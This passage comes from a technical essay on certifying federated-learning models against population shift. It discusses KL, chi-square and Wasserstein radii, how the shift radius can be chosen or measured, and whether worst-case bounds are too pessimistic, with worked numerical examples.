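A smaller radius may still be enough, because the certificate depends only on the clients' risks. Suppose a client's risk depends only on its total share of high-resolution images and falls as that share rises. This share follows a Dirichlet distribution with coefficients 3.4 and 2.2, and the target swaps them. The same formulas then give smaller divergences. The table shows how much a group that makes up 10% of source clients could grow, without sampling slack.

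| What a client's risk depends on | KL shift | Largest target share | Chi-square shift | Largest target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight proportions | 1.06 | 71% | 11.5 | 100% |
| Total high-resolution share | 0.63 | 55% | 3.1 | 63% |

In this simplified model, the worst-served 10% of source clients correspond to 43% of target clients. A bound of 55% or 63% would look quite close to that on a plot, but the developer could calculate the smaller radii that give those bounds only by knowing how the target was made and how resolution affects the model.

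The theorem's chi-square guarantee doesn't cover the colour-shifted target at any finite radius, even though the plotted bound held. The middle coefficients are 0.25 and 0.75, so $2b_i-a_i$ is negative for the colourful images and the chi-square divergence is infinite. The target has too many clients with almost no colourful images, and such clients are very rare in the source.

The close fit also suggests that the plotted bounds omit the sampling slack, though the text is unclear on this point. For 500 clients, the theorem's slack is about 0.4 even at a chi-square radius of 0.25, and a curve raised by that much could hardly follow the target closely.

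### The Wasserstein plots

For Wasserstein shifts, the theorem covers only the average risk, but the certified curves are for the share of badly served clients. Najafi and colleagues extended the method to this share to see whether it might work, plotted the curves for several radii, and found the results positive. Nobody has proved that these curves are valid bounds on the share, so the plots can't confirm the theorem for the average.

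The comparison is also easier than a test with a new city. Random distortions create the clients, and according to the captions, samples of 500 clients are compared with the population of 1,000 that contains them. The true shift therefore appears to have been zero apart from sampling error, so a bound that allows for a positive shift should hold easily.

Najafi and colleagues note that the bounds remain tight when an adversary shifts the distributions, as in Sinha and colleagues. This test shows that some target distribution is bad enough to bring the risk close to the bound. But if the same attack computes the clients' answers and creates the target, the bound and the risk on that target will agree even when the attack misses the worst inputs.

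Including the full slack would probably have made the Wasserstein certificate useless on these images. If the transport cost is Euclidean distance and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most $\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx55$ apart, so for 500 clients the theorem adds $55\times0.096\approx5.3$ to the mean radius. By comparison, the random vector $\delta^{(k)}$ moves an image by about 2.8. An ordinary classifier's worst-case loss would almost certainly be 1 at a mean radius above 5. The bound with a transport penalty fixed beforehand avoids this increase, though it still needs a sensible transport cost.

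### Clients that nobody simulated

Real clients differ in ways that random label proportions don't reproduce. Yuan and colleagues divided EMNIST digits among clients by writer, and also made artificial clients from the digits by drawing label proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. The artificial clients had more unequal labels, but the participation gap between clients who took part in training and those who did not was much smaller than for the real writers. Artificial clients made from CIFAR images by the same method also showed very little gap.

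The likely reason is that each writer forms a 6 in their own way, whereas the artificial clients all take their sixes from the same pool. When Yuan and colleagues mapped the raw images in two dimensions, each writer's images clustered together, while an artificial client's images were spread out like the full dataset. They propose a different method, semantic partitioning, to make artificial clients behave more like real ones. Najafi and colleagues' label experiments use the kind of division that produced almost no gap, although EMNIST already comes with a division by writer.

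The gap also depends on the task and the length of training. It was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 with the same model and settings. On two text tasks, one built from Shakespeare's plays and the other from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, the gap was large or grew during training. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the participating clients.

Training clients and unseen clients come from the same meta-distribution, so a participation gap between them is not a population shift. The gap can still make a certificate false if the tested clients also trained the model. If their losses are 0.02 too low, the slack of 0.055 for 500 clients is large enough to cover the error. With 15,000 clients the slack is only 0.01, so the certificate would probably be false.

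Ma, Li and Peng (2024), in *Beyond the Federation*, studied clients outside the network that trained the model and found that existing methods performed significantly worse on them. Their remedy learns a graph of how the training clients are related and uses it to find the influential ones. More recent work also concentrates on improving models for such clients. Li et al., in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping Under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, report that their method, Feroma, improved average accuracy by up to 12 percentage points over the best of ten earlier methods across six benchmarks. Such gains show that the choice of method matters, but they don't measure how much accuracy a fixed model loses between tested and unseen clients, which is the loss a certificate has to cover.

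### A test of the average-risk bound

A convincing test would use two real networks, such as phone users in two cities, and a model trained on neither test sample. Testing on hospitals would be harder, because a sample of 30 hospitals gives a slack of 0.22 even for the bound with a fixed penalty $\gamma$. The researchers would publish the model, the transport cost, $\gamma$, the radius $\varepsilon$ and the allowed failure probability before seeing any losses from the second city.

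They would then draw 500 clients at random from the first city and collect one answer from each, following up with those who don't respond. If the clients resembled A, B and C, the certificate for $\gamma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.04$ would be 0.421, including all the slack. Clients would have to compute proven upper bounds on their answers, because a local search could make the certificate too low.

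Suppose the researchers have ordinary losses from 5,000 random clients in the second city. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between the mean of these losses and the city's average risk at 0.017 in either direction, with 95% confidence for each direction. A mean above 0.438 would therefore be good evidence that the certificate is false, and a mean below 0.404 would be good evidence that it is true. Between those values, the researchers would need more clients.

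They should also report the certificate for an unchanged population, which is 0.171 in this example. If the second city's average risk is below 0.171, the test provides little evidence that allowing for a shift was useful. The most informative cities are those where the unchanged-population certificate fails and the one with a radius holds. The distance between the certificate and the observed mean also matters, because a certificate of 1 would pass every test.

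A single success is weak evidence that the failure rate is within the promised 5%. If 59 independent repetitions produced no failures, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, since $0.95^{59}<0.05$. Using new clients for each repetition would require 29,500 clients from the first city.

Repeating the test in the same two cities checks the sampling but is a poor check on the radius, because the distance between those cities is the same each time. To check the radius, the researchers would need many pairs of cities and a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing each pair's radius without using the second city's losses.

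## Where the shift radius comes from

Data from Hong Kong alone can't determine the radius, because they would look the same whatever New York was like. Najafi and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is known and plot their bounds at several values. They warn in their impact statement that the certificates may give "a false sense of robustness" if nobody checks the assumptions about the shift.

If the radius is slightly too small, the resulting error in the bound is limited. With $\gamma$ fixed at 5, each extra 0.01 of distance adds at most 0.05 to the bound. If the developer certifies 0.421 for $\varepsilon=0.04$ and New York is actually 0.06 away, its average risk is still at most 0.521, with the same 95% confidence. A rough estimate of the distance is therefore useful, if the developer can get one.

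### Learning from earlier launches

A developer who has already launched in other cities can use those results to choose $\varepsilon$ for New York. For each earlier launch, let the required radius be the smallest radius at which the worst-case average for the tested city reaches the average risk later observed in the new city. For example, if the tested city's clients were like A, B and C and the new city's average risk was 0.25, the required radius is 0.017. If the average risk didn't rise, the required radius is zero. The developer then sets $\varepsilon$ to the largest required radius so far.

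This rule, derived here, has a guarantee if New York is exchangeable with the earlier launches. With 19 earlier launches, New York's required radius exceeds all of theirs with probability at most 1/20. The certificate with a fixed $\gamma$ holds at every radius at once, so the resulting bound fails with probability at most 10% in total, ignoring sampling error in the earlier radii. The rule doesn't require measuring the distance between two cities, which may be much larger than the required radius.

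Exchangeability is hard to believe, though. Companies tend to expand first to places that resemble their home market, so New York may well differ from Hong Kong more than any earlier city did. Few developers have had 19 launches, either. With only three earlier launches, the chance that New York differs from Hong Kong more than all three of those cities did can be 25%, even if the cities are exchangeable.

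A developer with no earlier launches can choose a radius from variation within Hong Kong. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, do this for conformal prediction sets. They argue that variation in the current data suggests how far future data may shift, which could be at least as far as parts of the current data already differ. Their method draws random directions in the space of inputs. Along each direction, it examines every slab between two parallel planes that contains at least a chosen share of the data. It raises the cutoff for the prediction sets until, for most directions, the sets cover a target share of labels, such as 90%, even in the worst slab. The radius is the f-divergence radius that gives the same cutoff.

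The same idea works for clients. Suppose half of the clients in Hong Kong's worst-served district are like B and a quarter are like each of A and C, so the district's average risk is 0.1375. The chi-square radius must be 0.11 for the whole city's bound to reach 0.1375. That radius covers every district and every mixture of districts. But New York may not be a mixture of Hong Kong's districts, and Cauchois and colleagues call their own method for estimating the shift "heuristic".

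They also prove how far coverage can fall if the chosen radius is too small. In the chi-square case with plenty of data, prediction sets built for 90% coverage at a radius of 0.25 still cover at least 82% of labels when the true shift is 1.

### How far can the population move?

The developer can start from the highest average risk they would accept and report the largest radius at which the bound stays below it, instead of estimating the radius. For A, B and C and a tolerance of 0.30, this tolerance radius is 0.027. The average risk has to rise by 0.183 to reach the tolerance. The smallest shift that raises it this much uses 0.010 of the radius to move the tenth of all data that lie 0.1 from an error, and 0.017 to move half of the sixth that lie 0.2 from one.

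With 500 clients and $\gamma=5$, including the slack reduces the tolerance radius to 0.0157. The developer may choose the tolerance after seeing the answers, or publish the certificate for several radii, as in the table.

| Shift radius | Certificate | A change of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.221 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.271 | A tenth of the data move by 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.421 | 4% of inputs become entirely new, with the same labels |
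| 0.10 | 0.721 | Every data point moves by 0.1 |

Akter and colleagues do something similar in their certificate for language models. Their allowance for shift has two parts. The first is half the sum of the differences between each client's share of the test data and its share in deployment, which the server can calculate. The second is the average drift in the clients' own data, which they call "a declared sensitivity parameter" unless an independent audit sample limits it. If half of New York's data came from clients like B, the first part would be 0.167, so even with no drift the bound would be $0.117+0.167=0.283$, about twice the true average of 0.1375. Akter and colleagues note that a large enough shift can correctly force their system to accept no answers.

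Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, turn the tolerance radius for reweighting into a score between 0 and 1. They look for the smallest Kullback-Leibler shift that brings a statistical quantity to zero and report $s=e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough. For the mean of a variable $Z$, this reduces to a search over one number:

$$s=\inf_{\lambda}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Z}\right].$$

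To apply it here, let $Z$ be a client's risk minus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.15, the values for A, B and C are $-0.05$, $0.05$ and $-0.10$, which gives $s=0.87$ and a tolerance radius of 0.139. The minimising $\lambda$ also identifies the nearest population whose average risk reaches the tolerance. This mix of 25% clients like A, 58% like B and 17% like C is easier to discuss than a radius.

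This calculation changes only the proportions of clients. Gupta and Rothenhäusler call this kind of restricted version "directional" and introduce it because the general version "might be very conservative". If the calculation could also reweight individual data points, $s$ would be 0.995 and the tolerance radius only 0.005.

They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which corresponds to a tolerance radius below 0.51. They also say the threshold should depend on the expected shift, and the examples here show why. The rule would flag the model with $s=0.87$, although that model tolerates more than twice the original shift to New York, which was only 0.059. A model that only just passed would not be safe under the shift of 1.06 between the simulated resolution populations.

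With a tolerance of 0.30, the client-level $s$ is 0, the most stable value possible, because no mixture of A, B and C has an average risk above 0.20. Yet moving the data by an average of 0.027 raises the risk to 0.30. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines both kinds of change. Its measure is the smallest weighted total of moving and reweighting data points that raises the risk to a threshold, with $\theta_1$ weighting the amount of moving and $\theta_2$ the amount of reweighting. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, only reweighting remains and the measure reduces to one like the s-value. If $\theta_2$ is infinite and $\theta_1=1$, it is the Wasserstein tolerance radius.

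Moving data points and reweighting them have no common unit, so these weights determine how much each counts toward the size of the shift. In the example with plain distance, reaching 0.30 takes a shift of $0.027\,\theta_1$ by moving alone and $0.12\,\theta_2$ by reweighting alone, in Kullback-Leibler units. Moving gives the smaller shift if the weights are equal, and reweighting does if $\theta_1$ is ten times $\theta_2$. The choice of weights can change which model looks better. When Blanchet and colleagues compared neural networks that predict income from census data, training against perturbed inputs gave the more stable network when $\theta_1$ was small, while training that emphasized high losses did better when $\theta_2$ was small.

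They also let one input feature change at a time, which helps identify the shifts that matter. The income models were unusually sensitive to a feature recording whether a person is American Indian. The network was right for 82% of people overall but for only 72% in the racial group where it was least accurate.

These measures show the developer what to find out about New York, but they don't estimate how far New York's data is from Hong Kong's. A model with a larger tolerance radius could still fail in New York if its data changed more.

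### Measuring the distance with data from the new city

If some New York clients share a few data points, the developer can try to measure the distance. The distance between pooled distributions is enough to bound the average risk, so one data point from each of several hundred clients would be a suitable sample. Linear programming can then find the plan that moves the Hong Kong sample onto the New York sample with the smallest average distance.

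With high-dimensional data, however, two samples can be far apart even if they come from the same distribution. The following lower limit is derived here for data spread evenly over the unit cube in $d$ dimensions. Let $V_d$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1. At most a share $nV_dr^d$ of the distribution lies within $r$ of any of $n$ sampled points. If $r$ makes this share one half, at least half of the distribution has to move by $r$ or more to reach the sample, so

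$$W(P,\widehat P_n)\geq\frac12\left(\frac{1}{2nV_d}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The average distance between two independent samples is at least as large, because averaging over the second sample gives back $P$ and the distance is convex. In ten dimensions, where $V_{10}=2.55$, two samples of 1,000 points are on average at least 0.21 apart, although the true distance is zero. With a million points each, the lower bound is still 0.11. Reducing it to 0.027, the earlier tolerance radius, takes about a trillion points each.

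Overestimating the distance keeps the certificate valid but makes it looser. A radius that is 0.21 too large adds 0.42 to the certificate even at $\gamma=2$. Comparing only a few features makes the estimate converge faster, but it misses changes in everything else.

If the New York data have labels, it is better to use them to bound New York's average risk directly. Suppose 50 randomly chosen New York clients each provide one labelled data point and the model's mean loss on these points is 0.14. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of $0.14+0.173=0.313$ on New York's average risk. This is lower than the 0.421 from 500 Hong Kong clients and requires no shift radius. About 20 such New York clients would be enough to match the Hong Kong certificate.

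The practical difficulty is getting fresh data from the right population. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study an auditor who checks a model owner's claim about a mean score. To tell apart two means that differ by $g$, the auditor generally needs on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh data points, however much the owner helps. The owner's help can only reduce how many of those points the auditor has to evaluate, to about $1/g$. For $g=0.05$, that is about 400 data points and 20 evaluations, up to constants. With synthetic data from a generator that both parties can run, about $1/g$ data points are enough. But as Couteau and colleagues point out, evaluations are rarely meant to measure performance on the synthetic data themselves, and their proofs do not establish whether those data resemble the real population.

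Without labels, the developer can measure only the distance between inputs. This can underestimate the distance between the labelled datasets but never overestimate it, because any plan that moves labelled data also moves the inputs, and moves them no farther. For example, a new city where people take the same photographs but label them differently would appear to be at distance zero.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that answer only when a confidence score is high enough, with a target precision of 90% among the answers. In one test, 30% of users' requests fell outside the topics the classifier covered, and precision dropped to 75.3%. Reweighting the earlier data to match the new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests.

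In a second test, Priye and colleagues changed the correct outcomes while keeping the distribution of inputs the same. The density ratio was therefore 1 for every input, so reweighting could not help. At 5% shift severity, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of shifts of 2.5% severity within 2,000 checks.

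### Treating the shift as random

A worst-case analysis assumes that the new population differs from the old one in the way that raises the model's risk most. One could instead assume that the shift has a given size but a random direction. Cauchois and colleagues take an intermediate approach, drawing the directions of their slabs from a distribution that the developer chooses and allowing coverage to fail for a small share of them. If that share is zero, the method must again cover the worst direction. They suspect that covering every direction "may be too stringent for practical purposes".

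A simple model, derived here, shows how much randomness can help. Suppose there are $m$ equally common kinds of client with risks $r_1,\dots,r_m$, mean $\bar r$ and variance $v$. In the target, kind $j$ becomes $1+d_j$ times as common. The deviations $d_j$ sum to zero and their squares average $\varepsilon$, so the chi-square shift is $\varepsilon$. Now assign the deviations to the kinds in random order. The change in the average risk is $\frac1m\sum_jd_j(r_j-\bar r)$, which has mean zero. Two different deviations have covariance $-\varepsilon/(m-1)$, and working out the variance of the sum gives

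$$\operatorname{Var}\left(R(\mu')\right)=\frac{\varepsilon v}{m-1}.$$

The worst-case increase in average risk is $\sqrt{\varepsilon v}$, which is $\sqrt{m-1}$ times the standard deviation of the average risk under a random shift. Suppose there are 102 kinds of client, a third with A's risk, a third with B's and a third with C's. At a radius of 0.25, the worst-case average risk is 0.148, while the standard deviation under a random shift is 0.003. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution, the average risk under a random shift exceeds 0.130 with probability at most 5%.

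This figure depends heavily on $m$, the number of kinds whose proportions change separately. If New Yorkers have older phones and the model works badly on old phones, all the badly served kinds of client become more common together. In the extreme case where all clients like A move together, as do all clients like B and all clients like C, $m$ is 3 and the standard deviation rises to 0.022. Cantelli's limit is then higher than the worst case, so the random model gives no improvement. The developer now has to make an assumption about $m$ as well as $\varepsilon$, and the Hong Kong data can't confirm either.

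### Are worst-case shifts too pessimistic?

Critics are right that worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic for high-dimensional data. Invisible changes to images can push a Wasserstein bound to 1, but the differences between real cameras aren't chosen to cause errors. Suppose an image of 10,000 pixels is 0.1 away from an error in the worst direction, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is nearly flat. A random change of length $L$ typically moves the image by only $L/\sqrt{10{,}000}=L/100$ in that direction, so it would need a length of about 10 to cause the error. That is as large as the change to the brighter cameras.

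The random model is too optimistic in another way. It implies that a new population is about as likely to be easier for the model as harder. Cauchois and colleagues cite new test sets that Recht and others built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Published accuracies fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet, although nobody was trying to make the images harder. (Some of the drop may have come from developers tuning their models to the old test sets.)

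Cauchois and colleagues note that a model usually has higher losses on groups that are rare in its training data. A new city may have more people from those groups, in which case the shift would tend to raise the model's average loss even without an adversary.

Defenders of the worst case are right that a certificate has to cover every shift the developer can't rule out, but their case is weaker for including changes that the developer could rule out. If there is good evidence that clients' own data will stay the same and only the proportions of clients will change, the chi-square bound at a radius of 0.25 falls from 0.277 to 0.148. This reduction is much larger than the further drop to 0.130 from assuming a random direction, and it rests on a claim about New York that other people can check. The 0.130 is useful as a forecast for planning a launch, provided that the developer doesn't present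 it as a certificate.
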